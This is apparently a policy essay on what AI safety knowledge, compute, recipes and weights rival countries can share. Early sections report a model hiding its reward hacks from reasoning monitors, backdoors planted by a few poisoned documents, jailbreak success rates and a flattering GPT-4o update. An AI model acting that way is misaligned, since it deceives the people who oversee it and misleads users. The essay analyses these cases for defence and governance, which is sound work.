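Alignment research is harder to share because lessons about a model's behaviour often come from the details of its training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a recent example. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

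In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts, or hacks, to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

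If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. On that assumption, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell from about 89 to 80. That is a fall of about 10 per cent, much smaller than the 61 per cent drop in hacking-related words. A developer that counted only the words would have thought the model was improving, although its behaviour was getting worse.

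Every developer can use Google's advice not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and to check that no penalty reaches the reasoning by accident. The percentages and the comparison run make the advice believable, and they reveal almost nothing about how to build Gemini. Google did not need to share the tasks, the grading program or the training settings, which would have been far more useful to a competitor. The evidence comes from only one small run, but a partner who doubts the result can repeat the experiment on an open-weight model.

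Warnings like this one can spread through ordinary scientific reports. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 expert contributors, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report's list of nominating countries and organisations includes China but not the United States, although American researchers and companies took part.

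A method that tells a developer what to do is harder to share without revealing the training recipe than advice about what to avoid. Suppose a company finds that its model deceives users half as often if 3 per cent of the examples in late training show models admitting mistakes. A partner would want to know what those examples look like, when to add them, and what the other 97 per cent contain, since the right percentage may depend on the rest of the mixture. Answering these questions would reveal much of the company's late training. The company would expose much less if it shared only the general idea, but the partner would then need months of experiments to find the right mixture.

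Caution about sharing older alignment methods is pointless. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that open-source projects now release data, code and recipes for improved versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A company can also share only its conclusion and let an outsider check the reasoning. Anthropic (2025) did this with a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. It redacted part of the text and included a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This works for conclusions about one company's model, but a partner doesn't learn from it how to make its own model safer.

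### Misuse classifiers and their training examples

A misuse classifier is a program, usually a smaller AI model, that reads a user's request or the main model's answer and estimates how likely it is to be dangerous. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it for review. Engineers train the classifier on dangerous and harmless examples, and borderline examples are the most useful.

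Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. To reduce these false alarms, engineers need many examples of harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a nursing student's question about how anthrax spreads. A company can share these examples with a partner at little risk, which saves the partner a great deal of work.

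A good collection of dangerous examples covers many ways of asking for help with a weapon, including disguised requests that fooled earlier classifiers, so a malicious user could treat it as a list of requests to try. If it also contains the model's answers, it may be a partial manual. Companies can instead share a written description of what to allow and what to block. In a method Anthropic described in 2025, a language model generates the training examples from such a description. A partner can then produce its own examples, although it needs a model that will write them and someone qualified to check them.

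Sharing the finished classifier is risky because an attacker with a copy could test thousands of rewordings in private until one got through. Without a copy, the attacker has to use an account, which the company can suspend after repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries could already get round a model's defences about half the time, judging by developers' own tests of prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to bypass safeguards. If the tries were independent, the defences stopped about 93 per cent of single attempts.

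The owner could instead run the classifier as a service and return only a score. But the partner would have to send its customers' requests abroad, which few governments would accept. It is probably sensible for rivals to share no more than the design, the harmless examples and the error rates. Close allies could also exchange dangerous examples for a narrow subject, with the same limits on copying that Britain might put on its secret virus questions.

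### Filtering dangerous training data

Developers can also remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. A filter might first pick out documents that contain certain technical terms, then use a classifier to decide which to discard. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against complicated dangers, such as help with developing a weapon, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It also seems to protect open-weight models better than training them to forget the material afterwards. But developers can't be sure of finding every dangerous document in a huge data set. Filtering is also less suited to some dangers, such as hacking, because a model that has learned nothing useful for hacking would probably be bad at programming.

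The filtering method and the evidence that it works are safe to share. The list of filter terms is more sensitive because experts chose them to mark what a weapon maker most needs to know, so a reader could learn from it what to look for. The discarded documents are even more sensitive because they save a weapon maker the search. A developer should delete these documents or guard them closely, even if they all came from the public internet.

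Digital fingerprints offer only a partial solution. An ally could send the fingerprints of known dangerous documents, and the developer could remove any file that matched, but changing one character in a file would prevent a match. Fingerprints of single terms would hide very little, because anyone could fingerprint every word in a chemistry dictionary and compare the results.

At the other extreme, a developer can disclose too little to help anyone. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists "safety filtering" among the steps Google applied to the training data. A foreign developer can't tell from the card which subjects Google filtered or whether the filtering worked. Google could have published the model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, alongside the score of a similar model trained without the filter, and still kept the list of filtered subjects secret.

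### Safety findings that help attackers

Some research on defences also shows attackers that a plan is practical. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model of any size misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Developers needed to know this because many would have assumed that so few documents have little effect in a huge data set, but attackers also learned that one person could do the job. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This result gives companies a reason to check narrow training data, but saboteurs can also learn from it that the damage may spread.

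In both cases the general finding is worth publishing, because defenders can act on it and attackers would still have to work out the details. But only people who can repair the affected models need the exact documents or prompts, much as the 2017 exemption for intrusion software covers reports to whoever can fix a flaw. One public contest produced more than 60,000 successful prompt injection attacks, which would help a developer train its defences but would also save an attacker months of work. If some of the attacks work on both American and Chinese models, each developer could receive those that affect its own, though an attack on one model often works on others.

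### What a partner has to be shown

The table starts with the purposes that require the least disclosure.

| What the partner wants to do | What it must receive | What the owner can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a known training mistake | The warning and enough evidence to believe it | The model, tasks, grader and data |
| Apply interpretability to its own models | Papers and code, mostly public already | The owner's weights and activations |
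| Build a misuse classifier | The design, written rules and harmless examples | Dangerous examples and the finished classifier |
| Filter its training data | The method, and possibly the list of terms | The discarded documents |
| Study the owner's closed model | Remote access to activations | The weights, if the host's limits hold |
| Copy a new alignment method | Much of the late training recipe | The weights and earlier training |

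The partner's expertise can change this order. China has specialists who could write a list of dangerous biological terms, so it would need only the filtering method. A small country with an AI company but no weapons experts might need the list too, and would probably be less able to keep it secret. The list's owner could offer to filter the company's training data, but the company would then have to show that data to a foreign government.

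## Compute that several countries use

A country can lend compute to a partner and later take it back, which it can't do with a training method or a list of filter terms. The partner's researchers use the chips over a network, and the chips stay in the owner's building. When the loan ends, the partner keeps its findings and some experience but loses access to the chips.

Compute is still sensitive, because the same chips can serve safety experiments and hostile projects. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival may benefit from both the results of joint work and the resources a partner supplies for it. The borrower also takes a risk, because whoever runs the cluster can read the borrower's code and data. The owner can also cut off access at a bad moment, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

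### What public supercomputers already require

In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on government-funded supercomputers and credits for companies' services. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 and, in the first call for projects, asked for work on safe and trustworthy AI. Applicants must be based at an American institution. The foundation also helped pay for Nexus, an AI supercomputer that Georgia Tech (2026) opened in October to researchers across the country.

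European governments buy supercomputers together through a body called EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H200. If nobody else used it, JUPITER could train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model in just under five months. Researchers in the EU and in countries associated with its research programmes can apply for time on these machines. A scheme that EuroHPC opened to AI companies in 2025 handles requests for up to 50,000 chip-hours quickly and reviews larger ones more slowly.

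These rules mainly ration a scarce resource and favour the funders' own scientists. They were reasonable for that purpose, but a cluster that rivals share would need stricter rules.

### A safety cluster from application to results

Suppose the United States, China and several European countries set up a cluster of 2,000 H200 GPUs in Switzerland for safety research. Only institutions can apply to use it, so that a university or national AI institute is responsible for what its staff do. Each institution names everyone who will have access and discloses who owns or controls it.

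A panel with reviewers from every member country then considers what researchers could learn from the experiment and what a hostile user could do with the same chips. A proposal to study how a model represents lies should pass easily, but one to measure how much extra training improves a model's hacking probably belongs in a national facility. A government with a veto could block projects that might embarrass its own companies, so the panel should give written reasons for every refusal. Because reviewers will see their rivals' ideas before publication, some teams will keep their best ideas away from the cluster.

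Passwords alone are a poor way to identify users. In May 2020 several European supercomputers, including Britain's ARCHER, went offline after intruders logged in with stolen credentials, and some of the intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Jülich, the German centre that hosts JUPITER, makes users list the network addresses from which their login keys will work. The safety cluster could also issue physical security keys. A January 2026 American export rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, similarly requires the buyer to check its customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. None of these checks would stop an approved researcher from running a job for someone else.

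The host therefore has to control the workloads too. The safest arrangement resembles NDIF, the American service for studying open-weight models. The host loads the models, and users can read and change activations but cannot change the weights. The host also disconnects the machines from the internet while jobs run, because a user could otherwise direct a capable model to attack outside networks, even without training it. But some safety research needs training. To test a lie detector, for example, researchers may first have to train a model to lie. The panel could allow this on a separate part of the cluster and limit the model's size, and the host would delete the weights afterwards.

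Most research supercomputers run jobs through a scheduler, a program that records who ran each job, when, and on how many chips, but not what the chips calculated. The host could also record digital fingerprints of the code, models and data that each job loads, and check a sample against what the panel approved. Every member country should receive the same logs, because the host country could otherwise overlook misuse by its own researchers.

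Measurements, charts and short programs can leave the cluster after a check, but model weights stay inside. A cap on outgoing data, like the one Bau proposed for closed models, gives some protection if the check fails. The largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes. With a cap of one gigabyte a day per project, a thief using one project would need more than two years to copy it.

### Comparing a research grant with a frontier training run

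The host can also limit how much compute each project gets. Under the earlier assumptions (10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent efficiency), an H200 in training performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the hypothetical frontier run takes 83 million chip-hours.

An interpretability team wants to run 10 billion tokens through the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and study its activations. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so the job needs about 8 × 10²¹ operations. Experiments like this use chips inefficiently because they often pause to record activations. At 20 per cent of peak speed, the job takes about 11,000 chip-hours. The panel grants 50,000, which leaves room for mistakes and for training small networks to interpret the activations.

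| Job | Chip-hours | Share of the frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the Llama model on 100 million tokens | 170 | 0.0002% |
| Running 10 billion tokens through it | 11,000 | 0.01% |
| The whole grant | 50,000 | 0.06% |
| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million | 3% |
| Hypothetical frontier run | 83 million | 100% |

A cap of 50,000 chip-hours per project easily separates the experiment from the frontier run, which would need more than 1,600 such grants. Even a cap ten times as high would allow only 0.6 per cent of the run. A team that spent its whole grant training a new model from scratch would have less than a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The host should also limit how many chips a project can use at once. With 64 chips, the grant lasts about a month, which gives the host time to notice a job that looks wrong.

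### Why a simple cap fails

Instead of training a model from scratch, a user can fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or improve it at a particular task. One run on 100 million tokens would take about 170 chip-hours, so the grant would cover nearly 300 runs. A cap low enough to prevent even one run would also rule out the interpretability experiment, which needs more than 60 times as much compute. The danger here comes from which model the user started with, and chip-hours measure only the amount of computation.

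The outgoing-data cap doesn't solve this either. Engineers can store the changes from fine-tuning in a separate file, which for this model might take up only a few hundred megabytes. A user who had already downloaded the original Llama model could export that file within a day and combine the two at home. So the host needs the rule against changing weights, and someone has to inspect outgoing files.

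Users can also pool their grants. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Fifty-six grants would cover that run, although the figure leaves out earlier experiments and V3 is now far behind the frontier. Each team could train for a month, save the partly trained model and pass it to the next.

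The 2,000-chip cluster could award about 350 such grants a year, so 56 cooperating teams would probably attract attention. The host can make pooling harder by counting all projects under one parent institution together, blocking traffic between projects and refusing to load a partly trained model from an earlier project. If the teams still managed to pass the model on, 56 projects working one after another on 64 chips each would need about five years. Applicants should disclose their owners, because front organisations could be used to get round the limit on each institution.

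The size of the cluster also limits what users can train, even if they pool their compute. All 2,000 chips together would need almost five years for the frontier run. But they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in about two months, so even a modest cluster is worth guarding.

### The American rule on remote access

For a long time, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't legally buy. BIS had advised that remote use of software is not an export, and that advice extended to rented computing capacity, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another alert from the law firm Wiley. The interim final rule that repealed the control on model weights, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. Whether the chips need a licence now depends partly on who will rent them, although BIS did not redefine renting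 as an export.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) bases its licence requirement mainly on where a data centre's customer has its headquarters. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides significant compute to an entity that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea.

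If a foreign data centre starts providing that much compute to such customers after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already did so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster points out that American chips inside foreign-made servers count too, so buying a European supercomputer that contains them would not avoid the rule. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat.

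"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

For an H200 calculating with 16-bit numbers, this gives about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H200s, or fewer of a faster chip. At the assumed efficiency, 750 H200s would take nearly 13 years to train the hypothetical frontier model, but they could fine-tune existing models every day.

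The United States also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

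### What the rule would mean for the Swiss cluster

The Swiss cluster could probably give some Chinese researchers remote access without a licence. If each project may use 64 H200s at once, eleven Chinese projects running together would use 704 chips and stay just below the threshold, but a twelfth would exceed it. TPP measures speed, not total use, so 700 chips running all year might need no licence, while 1,000 chips running for one night might need one.

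This calculation assumes that regulators would count only the chips Chinese projects can use at the same time. They might instead count every chip the scheduler could assign to a Chinese job, which would mean the whole cluster. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how regulators add up chips across linked data centres. Linking the cluster to other European machines could therefore push it over the limit.

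It is also unclear whether Chinese universities count. The rule's summary refers to companies, but its explanation refers to any "entity", and a cautious host would assume that this includes universities. A Chinese citizen employed by a Swiss university should not count towards the threshold, because the test depends on where the institution is headquartered. This test suits a shared cluster better than the deemed-export rule, which depends on the researcher's own citizenship and residency.

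Moving the cluster could change whether it needs a licence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) states that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. An American site might therefore avoid the new licence requirement, although Chinese researchers would have the most reason to distrust it. Singapore might be more acceptable to both sides, but a host there without an American parent company would need a licence for the chips even if it admitted no Chinese users.

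The host may not be able to buy chips at all. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that sellers now refuse to supply companies that rent out AI computing if any of the capacity will go to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This is stricter than the American rule, which allows use below the threshold, and Nvidia's earlier limit of half of a customer's chips. If sellers treat research institutes the same way, a lawful plan to give Chinese teams 500 chips could fail before anyone applied for a grant.

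### The dispute over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a logical extension of its older ones, since a company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a ban on selling chips achieves much less if the buyer can rent thousands of them across a border.

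Supporters also point to smuggling. Nanos and colleagues estimate from trade and supply-chain data that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Smuggling on that scale is a good reason for the licences in the five added countries, but it supports the limit on renting less directly. If companies can still smuggle that many chips, closing the rental market may increase demand for smuggled ones.

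The Chinese government objects to the whole policy. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and accused the United States of interfering in scientific and technological cooperation between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the measure departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China has an obvious commercial interest in cheap access to these chips, but such a dispute could also end projects like a joint safety cluster.

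American critics have objected more to how the rule was made than to its aim. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. Commerce also issued it without first asking for public comment. Morrison Foerster calls some of its statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable".

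The threshold seems generous enough for safety research, and uncertainty about it may do more harm than the threshold itself. BIS could reduce that uncertainty by exempting clusters that keep shared logs, cap each project and prevent users from taking weights out. The rule's summary mentions an exemption for online shops' recommendations but none for safety research. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

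## Training recipes and algorithmic ideas

Limits on chips, such as the American rule on remote access, restrict how much computation a developer can do. A better training recipe lets the developer train a more capable model with the same amount of computation, and people can send the recipe abroad without anyone noticing.

### How each part of a recipe travels

Changes to a model's architecture are the easiest part of a training recipe to pass on, because anyone who hears them described can try them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes stabilizing training runs by keeping certain numbers inside each layer between −10 and 10. DeepSeek took this fix from a 2025 publication by OpenAI. It also trained most of the weights with Muon, an algorithm for adjusting weights that a small group of researchers had published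 in 2024.

| Part of the recipe | Example | How it travels |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Keep certain numbers in each layer between −10 and 10 | In a sentence |
| Settings | How large each adjustment to the weights should be | On a page |
| Data mixture | The shares of web text, code and mathematics | In a table, without the data |
| Training environments | Simulated workplaces with programs that grade the model | As a large body of code |
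| Practical skill | Knowing why a run failed | With people |

The bulkier parts are easier to guard. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, released almost everything used to build six models. The biggest model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, the data for the first stage of training take up 21.6 terabytes, and the code fills 17 repositories. Under the Swiss example's cap of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about a second to copy the settings, about two years to copy the weights, and about 59 years to copy the data.

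A data mixture is a short list of percentages, but a good one is hard to find. The K2 team compared three mixtures and predicted that the best one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model would be the worst at 32 billion. A partner who receives the right percentages can skip those experiments. But the predicted difference at the larger size was only about two points on the average benchmark score, and the team gained more from finding new and varied data.

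A training environment is far too large for an employee to memorise. It includes the tasks a model practises on, such as repairing a program or serving a simulated customer, along with the grader and the software that runs them.

Practical skill includes knowing what went wrong in earlier training runs. When the K2 team trained its smallest model on mathematics, its answers lost variety, so the engineers alternated between mathematics and programming. Companies seldom publish such details, so they spread mainly through the engineers themselves.

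Recipes are the hardest component to contain once people have seen them. A company can lock up its weights, and an inspector can count chips. Khan needed copies of the centrifuge designs, but an engineer who knows that a training method works may not need to copy anything. A laboratory that uses a leaked idea also looks the same as one that came up with the idea independently. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists several ways ideas spread between companies, including gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information, which doesn't require a leak.

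### The value of a recipe as compute saved

Researchers usually measure a better recipe by the compute it saves. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C / k, the new method is worth a k-fold increase in compute:

effective compute = k × actual compute

Suppose a recipe cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of k = 3. A training run that used to take 10²⁶ operations now takes about 3.3 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold in the repealed American control on weights, although the model is as capable as before. The developer could instead use the full 10²⁶ operations to train a model that would once have needed 3 × 10²⁶. For a rival with 50,000 chips, getting the recipe would be equivalent to getting another 100,000 chips, at least for training.

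The value of k can change with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations but 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A partner who tests a method only in small experiments may therefore badly underestimate it.

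### How fast recipes improve

The newest estimate of algorithmic progress is fairly low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates and finds that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. At that rate, developers need only 40 per cent as much compute as the year before for the same performance. The figure is meant mainly to describe the compute needed to run models, because Tadepalli wanted to know how much research a fixed number of chips could do. The main source, *The Price of Progress* (2025), infers a factor of about 3 a year from the falling prices of open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

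Estimates for training go much higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the rate might be 60 times for reaching a level of capability that another model has already reached. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours halting the development of more advanced AI. At 3 times a year, a run needs a tenth of its original compute after a little over two years. The same reduction takes one year at 10 times and about seven months at 60 times. A government that limits training by compute would have to lower its threshold just as fast.

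Earlier estimates were closer together. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of nearly 3 per year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 per year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Many of the estimates come from lines on a graph. A researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least training compute so far, and measures how quickly that minimum falls. The graph often has only a few points, which can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. *A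 Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this result as a warning. MIRI's estimate also uses this approach, taking a weighted average across several levels of capability.

Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. They may have to assume that all companies have equally good training recipes at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, one critic calculated that this assumption could make an estimate up to nine times too high.

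A third approach is to retrain old designs with and without each improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help mainly in large training runs. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain, which is less than the gain from better hardware. An earlier estimate of the gain from algorithms across the field was 22,000-fold. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the researchers had to extrapolate far to reach the size of real models.

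Epoch AI suspects that better data also account for much of the progress. This disagreement affects what a government should keep secret. If a few well-known ideas explain most of the gains and work best in large runs, withholding the next small trick achieves little, and limiting compute does more. If better data explain most of the gains, a government should worry mainly about data and training environments, which are also what it can best guard.

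### What laboratories publish and what they keep back

The leading American companies publish little about how they train their best models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method, citing competition and safety. But frontier companies still publish methods for training one model across several clusters, according to *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026). These methods would help a developer get round limits on the size of any one cluster.

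Chinese developers of open-weight models disclose much more. DeepSeek's V4 report gives the number of layers in its larger model (61), the amount of training text (33 trillion tokens) and the exact size of the adjustments to the weights. It also describes two fixes for unstable training, though the researchers do not fully understand why they work. An experienced team could probably rebuild the architecture from this. The section on data names categories, such as code, web pages and scientific papers, but does not give their proportions. DeepSeek has therefore published the parts that would spread most easily anyway and withheld much of what would take a competitor longest to reproduce.

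The K2 team says open releases disclose data pipelines less often than any other part of model development, and it published its own. Other models, including open-weight models from OpenAI and Alibaba, generated about 10 trillion tokens of the training text. The team left most of this text unchecked because even a wrong answer contains many correct steps. A competitor could hardly have guessed that from the finished model. Compared with four open-weight models from around the same time, the largest K2 model ranks first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks but is weaker at expert-level science.

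Openness also helps Chinese laboratories learn from one another. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that openness speeds up their work and the worldwide adoption of their models.

### What followers did with reasoning training

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. On some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI kept its method secret, but several laboratories built similar models within months. Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the idea in about two weeks. Competitors may need to know little more than that something works. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting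 the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The copy scored about 80 per cent on a test where the original scored 90.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models in its report on R1. It used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced the year before. The model answers the same question several times, and a grader gives each answer a score, r. The algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group:

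advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model being trained with GRPO produces eight answers, two right ones that score 1 and six wrong ones that score 0. The right answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. GRPO uses less memory and computation than an older method that needed a second model to estimate how good each answer ought to be.

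Small teams could use GRPO without having to invent a comparable method themselves. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes using it to train small models to plan trips, on at most 16 Nvidia chips. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a similar method for training one of DeepSeek's V4 models on 128 Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei. Neither team needed a large data centre, though both started from models that others had trained at great expense.

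A published method doesn't make up for a large shortage of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Both companies still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not freed them from having to find out what works. Richer companies can also copy whatever poorer ones publish. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Published recipes and distillation probably both helped keep that gap short, but nobody has measured their effects separately.

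### Whether to guard recipes

The main reason to guard training recipes is that a leaked recipe helps everyone who has chips. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. As recipes improve, a government that limits training has to lower its compute threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. Eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to restrict some research.

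Such restrictions would be hard to enforce. Governments could track and regularly interview the researchers who can advance the frontier, since there are still relatively few of them. But researchers can move to countries that do not cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of a secret research programme.

Opponents of secrecy argue that it makes companies race. A company whose lead depends on its training recipe has to keep finding better recipes before its competitors do. It might adopt a method that makes its models harder to monitor, for fear that a competitor will do so first. If every discovery became public immediately, companies would gain less from rushing. However, Google published the Transformer in 2017, and companies still raced to build on it. Companies can compete for chips, data and customers even when methods are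 public, and publication makes all of them faster.

Their stronger argument is that outside experts who can't see how a company trains its models have to take many of its safety claims on trust. They can ask questions, but they have to know what to ask, and the company can edit the answers. Governments then depend on technical advice from people whose employer has a stake in the decision.

Still, reviewers can check a safety claim without the company publishing its whole recipe. To find a mistake like Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, a reviewer would need to see what the grader rewards and which parts of the output the penalties affect. They could do this without copying the data or training environments, which a competitor would find hardest to rebuild. Reviewers could read the training code on the company's premises, though even plans to confine researchers to guarded data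 centres allow for some leakage. The choice of how much to share depends partly on whether a secret project with a better recipe is more dangerous than a government that has to rely on a company's word.

### When AI systems can rediscover a withheld idea

Secrecy may protect a recipe for less time once AI systems do much of the research. In an experiment described in a 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar amount of time. A simple forecast by METR suggests that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. As of August 2026, though, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI progress.

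Suppose a rival would need eight months of thinking and programming and four months of experiments to find a withheld method. If AI systems did the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the total would fall from twelve months to just under five (0.8 + 4). Experiments would take up most of that time, so a rival with few chips would still be slow. Independent discoveries of this kind are already plausible, because Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in cryptography with their own unreleased models, though not necessarily the same ones.

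Secrets might become easier to keep if a few people supervise thousands of AI agents, because fewer employees could take the recipe to a competitor. But the agents' records would contain much of the know-how that engineers used to keep in their heads, and a thief could copy those records.

Researchers disagree about how far AI could speed up its own development without more chips. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and the research done per chip rises fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, which Tadepalli does not treat as a forecast. The second was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of them, so Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI could target efficiency first. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026)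 adds that past gains came while compute was growing fast, so some gains credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would improve recipes more slowly than past trends suggest.

Barnett points out that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI can do the research. Governments would then have to control the models that do it, because anyone who obtained such a model's weights could use it on relatively few chips to look for new training recipes.

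## Trained weights

Unlike a stolen training recipe, stolen weights are already a finished model. Training the hypothetical trillion-parameter model takes 83 million chip-hours, or about $166 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Running a copy on sixteen H200s costs about $770 a day at the same rate.

A copy of a model's weights is more useful than an account with the company that made the model. Its holder can train it further, read its activations and ask it anything without leaving a record on the company's servers. The company also can't take the copy back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could withdraw the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies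 would keep working.

### Removing the safeguards

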